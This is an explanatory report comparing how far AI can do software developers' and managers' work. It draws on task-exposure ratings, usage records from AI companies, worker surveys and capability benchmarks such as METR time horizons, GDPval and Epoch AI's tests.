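The new ratings are not yet a settled replacement for the older ones, because no outside experts have validated the labels and the seven models used were fairly small but had to rate what much larger systems can do. On the same set of tasks, the models' average scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369. When Mouchel and colleagues left out the news passages, the survey facts and the instruction to split up tasks, the simple average put 69 million workers in exposed occupations instead of 39 million. That large a shift from a change in the instructions is a good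 reason not to read much into small differences between scores.

### A worked example

The example below uses six tasks from each job, most of them from the O*NET lists and some shortened. Only the label for correcting errors is a real rating, given by one of Mouchel and colleagues' models. The other labels and the shares of working time are made up for illustration, though the labels follow the 2026 instructions, which classify scheduling and report writing as E1 work.

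| Developer's task | Label | Junior developer's time | Lead developer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify software to correct errors | E1 | 40% | 15% |
| Design and develop software | E1 | 30% | 10% |
| Prepare project reports | E1 | 10% | 5% |
| Determine system performance standards | E2 | 5% | 10% |
| Analyse user needs and feasibility | E2 | 15% | 30% |
| Supervise programmers | E0 | 0% | 30% |

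| Manager's task | Label | Manager's time |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare staff schedules | E1 | 20% |
| Review financial statements and reports | E2 | 30% |
| Set prices or credit terms | E2 | 10% |
| Recommend sites for new facilities | E2 | 10% |
| Establish departmental goals and policies | E0 | 10% |
| Greet and assist customers | E0 | 20% |

If every task counts equally, the developer has three E1 and two E2 tasks out of six, so β at δ = 0.5 is (3 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 6, or 0.67. The manager has one E1 and three E2 tasks, which gives 0.42.

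A time-weighted score uses the share of the week spent on each class of task instead of the number of tasks in it. The lead developer spends 30% of the week on E1 tasks and 40% on E2 tasks, so the score at δ = 0.5 is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.50.

| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, tasks counted equally | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Manager, tasks counted equally | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
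| Junior developer, by time | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Lead developer, by time | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Manager, by time | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

When tasks count equally, the developer is more exposed than the manager at every value of δ, though the gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.17 as δ rises. When tasks are weighted by time, the junior developer is much more exposed than the manager, while the lead developer is only slightly more exposed at δ = 0 and equally exposed at δ = 1. O*NET would give both developers the same score because they have the same occupation. If real jobs resemble these examples, seniority could affect exposure as much as the choice between software and management.

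### Counting hours instead of tasks

Researchers have weighted tasks in several ways. Eloundou and colleagues gave full weight to "core" tasks, which O*NET defines by how many workers find them relevant and how important those workers rate them, and half weight to the rest. But important tasks don't always take much time. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of barbers, who rate both cleaning their instruments and cutting hair as highly important but surely spend much more time cutting hair.

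The time a task takes up is the number of times a worker does it multiplied by how long it takes each time. Five half-hour meetings a week, for example, take two and a half hours. O*NET asks workers how often they do a task but not how long it takes, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the missing part for 876 occupations:

1. They converted workers' answers about frequency, which range from hourly to yearly, into a number of times per day.
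2. They had a language model, GPT-5.2, compare the tasks in each occupation two at a time and pick the one that takes longer to do once. This produced a ranking from the longest task to the shortest.
3. They used a standard optimisation method to find durations that fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour working day.

They tried simply asking the model for durations, but the hours added up to more than people work. For 64% of occupations, the ranking didn't fit either, and they had to drop part of it to find a solution.

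Weighting by time lowers the exposure of most occupations but raises it for the most exposed. AI could speed up 44% of massage therapists' tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks fill only about 16% of their working time. Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, have about 37% of their tasks rated as highly exposed, but these include the long calculations that fill an estimated 89% of their time.

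Weighting tasks by time also replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 dropped are clerical or customer service jobs. The other two are web administrators and information security engineers, who spend a lot of time on planning and collaboration tasks that aren't exposed. Computer programmers join the list. This fits the idea that AI most affects people who spend their days writing code to a specification, and that technical workers who do more coordination are less exposed.

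One management occupation, training and development managers, also joins the top 25. It scores 0.500 in the 2023 ratings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a newer version of the rating instructions, so the time weights may not explain the whole difference. Still, developers evidently don't rank above every kind of manager.

Bagnoli and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that weighting hardly matters, but they weighted tasks only by how often workers do them. Their weighted and unweighted scores have correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 across occupations, depending on δ. Frequent tasks tend to be short. A manager might answer messages every hour and spend three days a year on the budget. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a statistically significant relationship between ranking tasks by frequency and ranking them by time in only 131 of the 876 occupations, and in those the relationship was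 inverse on average. So the high correlations don't show that counting hours would leave the scores unchanged. Mouchel and colleagues' time shares have the same weakness because they also rely on frequency.

To check the estimated hours, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked workers in five occupations, including 11 software developers and 10 human resources managers, to rank their own tasks by how long each takes. They compared the rankings with a statistic that is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The agreement between the estimates and the workers' combined ranking was 0.57 for developers and 0.66 for human resources managers. Individual workers agreed with their own group's ranking about as well, averaging 0.56 for developers and 0.50 for human resources managers.

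That is decent support for the order of the tasks, but it comes from very few people and doesn't check the hours, because the workers didn't record how they spent a week. Time diaries would be a much better test of the weights for developers' coding and managers' meetings, and could show how far junior and senior people in the same occupation differ. Without them, the time-weighted scores are better in principle than plain counts of tasks, but too imprecise for estimating how much of the gap between developers and managers would remain.

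### Routine and relational work within management

Management's average of 0.46 could hide some tasks that AI does well and others that it can barely do. Jourdan (2026) rates groups of managerial tasks separately in *AI Automates Routine Management and Raises the Value of Leadership*, a policy paper from the business school HEC Paris. Seven AI systems, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT-5, rated the same list of tasks on how much creative and social intelligence each one needs and how far AI could support or automate it.

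| Group of tasks | Exposure | What AI could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance and policy enforcement | Very high | Review documents, flag possible violations | Judge sensitive cases |
| Performance monitoring, scheduling and workflow | High | Combine figures, spot anomalies, rebalance workloads | Interpret context, coach, keep things fair |
| Financial and risk analysis | Moderate to high | Forecast, model scenarios | Weigh trade-offs and answer for the decision |
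| Customer service and support | Moderate to low | Handle routine questions | Win back trust in difficult cases |
| Team and people development | Low | Suggest training, prepare feedback | Mentor, handle conflict |
| Strategy, motivation, crises and culture | Low | Gather trends, draft materials | Set direction, win commitment |

The pattern is much the same as the one between the two jobs. Tasks with standard information, formal rules and measurable results score high, and tasks that depend on trust and relationships score low. A lead developer who schedules work and coaches junior staff does both kinds too. Jourdan borrows a distinction from the Harvard professor John Kotter between management, which keeps an organisation running as expected, and leadership, which changes it. This distinction doesn't match exposure exactly. Developing a team is management in Kotter's sense but scores low,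 while drafting communications is leadership but AI can help with it a lot.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the task scores. They are relative, they cover broad groups of tasks, and they come from AI systems that, as Jourdan notes, are imperfect judges of their own abilities. The systems may also be repeating the common view that leadership is distinctively human, which would appear often in their training data. Jourdan checked the ratings against 45 interviews with executives and AI specialists. The interviewees broadly agreed with the ratings, but they aren't a representative sample, and executives have an interest in believing that their most valued work is hard to automate.

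One of Jourdan's own examples doesn't quite fit the low rating for developing a team, which includes noticing good people. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, called management about the easiest job to give to AI after using it to summarise internal messages and assign follow-up work. The AI also highlighted the contributions of a quiet engineer whom colleagues had overlooked for promotion.

Jourdan expects managers to spend less time on supervision and more on people and direction as AI takes over routine work, and doesn't expect executive roles to disappear. The ratings can't show this because they don't measure how many managers a company will want. In a shipping group Jourdan describes, AI now adjusts vessel schedules as conditions change, which once took layers of managerial coordination. Managers there set priorities and decide which trade-offs are acceptable.

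## Usage records: what people do with AI at work

AI companies' records of what people ask their systems to do show far more software work than management work. In February 2026, tasks from computing jobs made up about a third of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, while tasks from management jobs made up 4% or 5%. But in surveys of workers, managers are almost as likely as computing staff to say they use AI. The records and surveys differ partly because the companies sort conversations by their text, usually without knowing the user's job.

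### Anthropic's observed exposure

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory used its data to score the observed exposure of each occupation, in Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*. The calculation has five steps:

1. A program compares each conversation with the O*NET task descriptions and picks the closest match.
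2. A task passes the usage threshold if it has at least 100 work-related observations, about 0.0025% of the traffic. The data cover Claude.ai and the API, the channel through which companies and developers connect their own software to Claude.
3. A task passes the feasibility filter if its β rating from 2023 is 0.5 or 1, which rules out E0 tasks.
4. A task that fails either test scores 0. A task that passes both scores 0.5 + 0.5 × a, where a is the share of its use that is automation. Pure augmentation therefore gets half weight.
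5. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by working time, which Claude estimated.

The table applies these rules to an imaginary manager with four tasks and made-up usage figures.

| Task | Share of time | Observations | 2023 rating | Automated share | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare staff schedules | 20% | 5,000 | E1 | 60% | 0.8 |
| Review financial statements | 30% | 2,000 | E2 | 20% | 0.6 |
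| Set prices | 20% | 60 | E2 | 50% | 0 |
| Establish departmental goals | 30% | 3,000 | E0 | 0% | 0 |

The manager's score is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.34. Without the feasibility filter, the 3,000 conversations about departmental goals would add 0.3 × 0.5 and bring the score to 0.49.

Computer programmers have the highest score of any occupation, at 75%. Customer service representatives come second, and data entry keyers score 67%. Computing and mathematical occupations as a group score 33%, against 94% on the theoretical measure. The 94% is an average weighted by time spent on each task and number of workers in each occupation, so it isn't comparable with the plain average of 0.74 from Frank and colleagues' list. Programmers are a small part of the computing group, so the group's 33% is a better guide to people who build software than the programmers' 75%. Massenkoff and McCrory give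 no figure for management in their text.

A score of 75% for programmers means that tasks filling at least 75% of their time show some use of Claude by somebody. It doesn't measure how many programmers use Claude for those tasks, or how much of each task they use it for. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) interprets a task's score as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling. The formula doesn't support that, because a task with 100 observations out of some four million scores as high as one with a million, if people automate both to the same degree.

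### Tasks that can never score

The feasibility filter sets a task's observed exposure to zero if GPT-4 rated it E0 in 2023, no matter how often people use Claude for it. About 44% of tasks fall below the cut-off, according to Steele and Cruz.

The filter can exclude many more of a manager's tasks than of a developer's. Judging by Frank and colleagues' scores, software developers had at most two E0 tasks out of 19 in 2023, while general and operations managers had between one and nine out of 17. Up to about half of a manager's listed tasks may therefore be excluded from scoring, whatever managers do with AI.

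The filter discards only the 3% of Claude use in the first four Economic Index reports that fell on tasks with a β of zero. But management tasks account for only about 4% of total use, so if a third of the discarded use came from managers, their recorded use would be about a quarter too low. Anthropic doesn't say which occupations the discarded use came from.

Some of the discarded use is probably misclassified. If a car owner asks Claude about a strange engine noise, the matching program may pick a mechanic's task, and the filter rightly removes it. But people also use AI for tasks that a rater would call unexposed (E0). Of the 1,288 tasks with positive observed exposure in Mouchel and colleagues' data, their own calibrated index rated 304 E0. Most of the 304 involved some drafting or documentation, but most of the time went to something else. Much managerial work is like this. A head of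 department might use Claude to test the reasoning behind next year's goals and still spend most of the time talking to colleagues. Because AI helped without halving the time, a rater could fairly call the task E0, and the filter would then discard a real use of AI.

Anthropic notes that it could update the ratings, but newer ones wouldn't necessarily raise managers' scores. For example, negotiating labour agreements dropped to E0 for some managers in the 2026 ratings. A filter based on those ratings would remove any observed exposure the task had, even if people's use of Claude for it didn't change.

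### Software and management on each platform

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares figures from several AI companies and a worker survey. The table shows its figures for the two groups.

| | Management | Computing and mathematical |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US employment | 7.1% | 3.4% |
| Share of Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| Share of Claude API traffic, February 2026 | 3.4% | 51.7% |
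| Microsoft Copilot applicability score (0 to 1), September 2024 | 0.135 | 0.295 |
| Share of users' ChatGPT messages that are about work | 50% | 57% |
| Share of workers who used generative AI at work in the past month, December 2024 | 45.2% | 47.9% |

The Claude and Copilot rows group conversations by the task they resemble, and they show a very large gap between computing and management. On Claude.ai, computing's share of use is about 9.5 times its share of employment, and on the API it is about 15 times. The ratios for management are roughly 0.6 and 0.5. In the last two rows, which group people by their job, the gap nearly disappears.

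*Learning curves*, the March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), gives slightly different figures for the same month, with 35% of Claude.ai conversations for computing tasks and 5% for management. Management's share was up from 3% in November 2025. The increase came partly from analytical work, such as preparing investment memos, and partly from answering customers' questions, neither of which is what people usually mean by managerial decisions.

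Coding is also moving from Claude.ai to the API, where people automate more. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai, largely because Claude Code sends its work through the API. Massenkoff and McCrory's formula weights automated use up to twice as heavily as augmentation, so this shift raises the scores of software jobs even if people use Claude for the same tasks as before.

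The newest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), also sorts conversations by what Claude produced, which gives a better view of writing and advice. In chat and Cowork, about a third of conversations end in a written product such as a document, and another third in an explanation, guidance or something similar. About a sixth end in code or other technical work. Among conversations about work, the most common results are:

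- documents and reports (20%)
- explanations (9%)
- email drafts (7%)
- analyses and summaries (6%)

Office workers of all kinds, including managers, produce these things. Plans and strategies often aren't clearly managerial. About 44% of them are for work, mostly for starting businesses or planning online content, and many of the personal ones are travel itineraries and workout schedules. These counts exclude Claude Code, where most of the output is presumably software.

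In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues studied about 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They matched each conversation to O*NET work activities and distinguished the user's goal from the AI's action. For example, if a manager wants to choose a supplier and Copilot lists the prices, the goal is a purchasing decision and the action is providing information. An occupation's applicability score is higher if people use Copilot for activities that make up much of the job, if the conversations succeed, and if the AI can handle a broad part of the activity. They judged success from users' thumbs up or down and from a program's estimate of whether the task was complete.

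Computing has the highest score of the 22 occupational groups, narrowly ahead of sales at 0.292. Management, at 0.135, scores below food preparation and serving (0.169), which is hard to believe if the scores are meant to rank how useful AI is in each job. A chatbot can answer questions about ingredients, as waiters do, but restaurants employ waiters mainly to bring the food. The low score for management is therefore weak evidence that AI has little to offer managers.

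**ChatGPT.** OpenAI's 2025 study, by Chatterji and colleagues, found that writing is the most common use of ChatGPT for work. More than 15% of conversations matched a single O*NET activity, editing written materials or documents. Work accounted for 57% of messages from people in computing jobs, only slightly more than the 50% for people in management and business, which suggests that ChatGPT is a general office tool.

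Google published a similar study of Gemini use, ATLAS, in 2026. TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reports that the study covered nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks in April. Non-routine cognitive work, which includes both programming and managing, made up about 35% of O*NET tasks but almost 65% of work-related use. In the median occupation with any recorded use, noticeable Gemini use appeared in only 21% of tasks. The few occupations above 75% included both software testers and human resources specialists.

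### Why the sources disagree

Each platform attracts different users. Anthropic sells a popular coding tool, so its records contain a lot of code. Yin and Ogut found that the computing share of Claude.ai conversations rose from 28% to 36% around the launch of Claude Code, then fell back to 32%. Between the first and fifth releases of the data, fourteen months apart, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Software developers' work can't have changed that quickly, so a good part of the movement must come from changes in who was using Claude and for what.

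Yin and Ogut tried to correct Massenkoff and McCrory's scores by adjusting each occupation for how over- or under-represented it is on Claude. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replaced programmers, statistical assistants and actuaries at the top. The correction probably goes too far, because it scales up the scores of occupations that are rare on Claude, which is how cashiers end up near the top. Massenkoff and McCrory's formula also doesn't count a task's use above a threshold of 100 observations, so programmers don't score higher just because there are many of them on Claude. Under-representation is a more serious problem, because the tasks of an occupation with few Claude users may never reach that threshold.

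Managers are fairly common on Claude, however. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in spring 2026 and linked their answers to their usage. People in management jobs made up 23% of respondents, more than three times their share of US employment, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Computing staff were about 30% of respondents, roughly the same as their share of use. The survey isn't representative even of Claude users, since people chose whether to answer and Anthropic dropped infrequent users, but sampling is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one for management.

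Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude for tasks other than management, and many respondents named judgement and management as abilities AI lacks. This explanation may well be right, since a founder who calls herself a chief executive might use Claude mainly to write code.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. An O*NET task combines a basic activity, such as editing, with its purpose in a particular job. A program given only the text can identify the activity but often not the purpose, so it tends to choose tasks with generic names. Editing documents accounts for more than 15% of OpenAI's conversations, though only 2.4% of workers are in jobs that list it as a task. Most people edit as part of other work, such as preparing a report or a legal document.

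This probably understates management in particular. If a department head pastes in a table of costs and asks whether to drop a supplier, the closest match could be an accountant's task, or simply gathering information. A question about how to handle a disagreement between two colleagues may match no task well, or may look like personal advice. If the department head has Claude Code build a tool to track suppliers, the session will probably count as computing. Bick and colleagues found that "Design computer or information systems or applications" is one of the most over-represented tasks in the conversation data, so some of the use recorded as software work may come from people in other jobs.

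Much of the software managers use is also missing from the records. Google's study excluded Workspace, its suite of email, documents and spreadsheets, as well as Gemini Enterprise and the paid API. Microsoft's data came from a public web chatbot, not from the assistants in Word, Excel and Outlook. OpenAI has records for ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for companies, but TechInformed points out that these leave out API-based tools, companies' internal applications and personal accounts. A manager who has an assistant summarise an email thread inside the email program may not appear in any of these studies. Developers' use of coding assistants made by other companies is missing too, so not all the omissions inflate software's share of recorded use.

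Surveys of firms avoid this problem because firms can report their use of any AI product. In a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, also reported by TechInformed, 52% of firms using AI used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Strategy's lead over IT is only weak evidence against the view that AI is mostly for technical work, because many small firms have no IT staff and using AI "in strategy" could mean anything from researching a market to choosing which one to enter.

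### Asking workers directly

Bick and colleagues avoided the matching problem by surveying workers directly, reaching about 13,900 employed Americans in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each person named their occupation and saw the ten tasks that appeared most important in it, based on O*NET data. They then ticked the tasks they do and those for which they regularly use generative AI. The survey can therefore measure the share of people doing a task who regularly use AI for it. Usage records can't provide this share because they don't include non-users.

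Use was highest in management and professional jobs, especially business, finance and computing. Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot data, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The ten most common tasks made up between 46% and 61% of use in the company records but 22% in the survey, which suggests that AI use at work is much less concentrated than it appears from the records.

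Exposure scores also predicted use only moderately, explaining between 5% and 53% of the variation across occupations, depending on the score. Jobs where people used AI more than the scores predicted tended to give workers a lot of autonomy. Bick and colleagues suggest that such workers face fewer barriers to trying AI and gain more from getting extra work done. Many managers report having a lot of freedom to make decisions. This freedom is often given as a reason why AI can't do a manager's job, but it may also lead managers to take up AI quickly.

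The survey is the better source on who uses AI, because it records each person's job and includes people who use no AI. But it doesn't measure well how much work AI does, because it counts both a manager who regularly asks a chatbot to reword emails and a developer who leaves a coding agent to write most of a program as users. The survey's tasks also come from O*NET, so it can miss decisions that the database doesn't list.

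The company records are more informative about how much work people delegate to AI, and people probably delegate much more in software. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself in each session on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork sessions, and about two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Google's study found that people tried to automate a task from start to finish in fewer than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work, compared with more than a quarter for routine cognitive work.

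## Tests of AI on software tasks and on managerial tasks

Usage records show where people choose to use AI, which depends on habit and on what companies sell as well as on AI's ability. Researchers can measure ability more directly by giving an AI system a task and judging the result. In these tests, AI does very well on software tasks with a clear goal, and it seems to do about as well on managerial tasks with a clear brief. It does much worse on both when it has to find the relevant facts itself or decide what matters. Most of what managers do has no good test, so the results give less support than people often assume to the idea that AI is worse at management.

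### How long a software task AI can complete

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, rates models by the length of the software tasks they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that a model has an even chance of completing. It measures how difficult a task is, and the AI itself usually finishes several times faster than a person. The calculation has four steps:

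1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages their successful times. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
2. An AI agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula h × (1/p − 1)^(1/s), where h is the 50% horizon, p is the success rate and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and s is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task, but its 99% horizon is under five minutes. Whether a firm can use an agent that fails half the time depends on how easily it can spot the failures.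 Failures also cluster by task, with GPT-5 always succeeding on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failing on another third.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the best models would have reached nearly 10 hours by May 2026 and about 30 hours by December. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The best models' time horizon is therefore probably more than two working days, but METR can't measure it precisely with those tasks.

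A bigger caveat is that METR's tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. The people who set the human times knew no more about each project than a new hire or a freelancer would. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an experienced developer's ordinary work, which depends on past conversations and familiarity with the code. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

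Time horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, from different starting points, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. So the software figure does not show the length of managerial tasks AI could complete.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A firm that relies on automatic tests needs to know whether code that passes them is good enough to use. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that a solution must pass. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 of the problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

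Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, and METR scored the models relative to that figure. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, for example, its score would be 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

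This is good evidence that test scores overstated how much of the agents' code was ready to use, but weaker evidence about what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so today's models may well do better. METR also suggests the gap makes it a little less surprising that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in its early-2025 trial.

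Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a project's tests were often written to check one particular change, so they can reject a different solution that works just as well. In METR's sample, this happened with one problem out of 27.

Both kinds of error weaken the argument that AI will automate coding first because code is easy to check. Automatic tests are still a far better training signal than anything available for managerial decisions. But deciding whether a change fits the project and will be easy to maintain takes judgement, much as it does for a manager to decide whether a report is good enough to send to a client.

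### GDPval: both jobs on one scale

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses the same method to compare AI with professionals in 44 occupations across nine sectors of the American economy. Its tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and judges whether the model's work wins, ties or loses.

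The reported result depends on whether ties are counted with wins. If 100 comparisons produce 35 wins, 20 ties and 45 losses, the model's win rate is 35%, but its rate of wins plus ties is 55%. The second figure makes the model look better than the professionals, even though it lost more comparisons than it won.

OpenAI's list of occupations includes software developers, financial managers, sales managers, general and operations managers, and supervisors of sales staff. At the launch in September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals in nearly every sector, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. Software developers were among the occupations in which AI matched or outpaced people on much of the work. The model also did particularly well in retail and wholesale, where four of the nine occupations are managers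 or supervisors. Scores have since risen sharply. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten professionals in 83% of comparisons.

GDPval therefore gives little sign that AI is better at developers' tasks than at managers' tasks. But it has only 30 tasks per occupation, too few to rank occupations precisely. A model with a true win rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from about 32% to 68% on 30 tasks by chance. The strong sector results are only indirect evidence about managers, since retail also includes pharmacists and wholesale also includes order clerks.

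The more serious problem is that someone has already done the hardest part before the model gets the task. One GDPval task is to write a procedure that a team of concierges will follow when taking reservations. The model gets a document listing the steps, a set of screenshots, the required format and a description of who will use the result. A manager would first have to notice that bookings were going wrong and decide whether a written procedure would help, and would afterwards have to persuade people to follow it.

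This affects software too, because somebody has to decide what a program should do before anyone can write it. But many developers receive their work as written requests, often from a manager, while managers more often have to write the requests. So GDPval probably overstates how much of the job AI could do by more for managers than for developers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on GDPval and two similar benchmarks to rise along with practical usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole professions.

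In a larger study of ordinary work, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers evaluated AI output on more than 3,000 tasks from the labour market. The preliminary results also suggest broad progress, with AI improving gradually at most tasks rather than suddenly at small groups of them. If that is right, AI should get better at managers' written work at much the same time as everyone else's, without a long delay after coding.

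### Finding the facts in a pile of files

Some newer benchmarks leave more of the preparation to the AI. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), professionals spent five to ten days on each of 33 simulated projects, planning the work and producing documents for a client. Agents then attempted 480 tasks using the files and software from these projects. Each task would take an experienced professional one or two hours. In January 2026, the best agent, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24% of the tasks on its first attempt.

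AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, comes closer to a manager's situation. Models have to search thousands of files, including emails, chat threads and meeting transcripts, and balance people's conflicting demands. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 scored highest but met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 of the tasks, no model scored above 50%. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* adds that weaker models fail at basic execution, and that the kinds of errors change as models improve.

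The 3% understates how much of the work AI can do. If a model met each of a task's 20 criteria 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 on only about 4% of tasks, even though most of its work would be right. The errors would still be a problem for a manager who has to sign the document, because finding three errors among 20 points may mean checking all 20. The benchmark is therefore a fair measure of how often people could use the work without checking it.

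Neither benchmark has a matching version for software, so neither can show whether buried information hurts AI more in managerial work than in software work, where developers also have to search old code and conversations.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own employees do. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no help.

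In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that a supervisor would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back, so the score doesn't mean AI can do 65% of the job. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment in which it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models.

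Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

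On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses in judgement would hurt a manager's work, because managers have to notice which result in a set of reports should change the plan and recognise when other people's work is better than their own.

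The leading score rose by 17 points in the month between the two rounds, a large gain, though the rounds may not be strictly comparable. The test also gets harder as AI improves, so a flat or falling average could hide progress. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that step.

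At Epoch, AI has struggled with clerical work as well as with judgement. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an earlier trial in which a researcher tried to hand over his own tasks. One was moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. OpenAI's web browser agent managed part of it but did badly on the footnotes. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better at writing an article from data he gave it. Even after two rounds of comments, he said he would rather rewrite the piece from scratch.

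Epoch's tasks come from a single small research organisation, whose own staff decided what counted as a good result. None of the tasks involves supervising people or spending a budget. They are still the most useful evidence here on judgement-heavy work, because those staff do the job themselves and the tasks include both coding and open-ended research. Epoch found a divide between kinds of task, and developers and managers both have tasks on each side of it.

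### Forecasting contests

Managers also have to estimate what will happen, such as whether a rival will launch a product or a new rule will pass. AI has caught up with professionals in contests that test this skill. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best forecasting programs on questions from May to August 2026, in a contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from about 20 points in spring 2025. AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems also took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines.

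These results are evidence that AI can handle uncertainty. Nobody can look up the answer to a forecasting question when it is asked, and the evidence is usually incomplete and contradictory. But each question is well specified, with exact wording, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, although the result takes months to arrive.

The contests measure what Agrawal and colleagues call prediction, but not what they call judgement. If a manager is considering opening a second warehouse, for example, an AI system might estimate a 70% chance that demand will grow by 10% next year. Someone still has to decide that demand is the right thing to forecast, and how much worse an empty warehouse would be than a backlog of late orders.

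### Running a shop

A few tests have AI models run a whole business, so that early mistakes affect later choices. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine. Each started with $500, paid a small daily fee, and had to order stock from suppliers, set prices and collect the cash. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while a person who tried it once finished with $844. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong, often because it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered.

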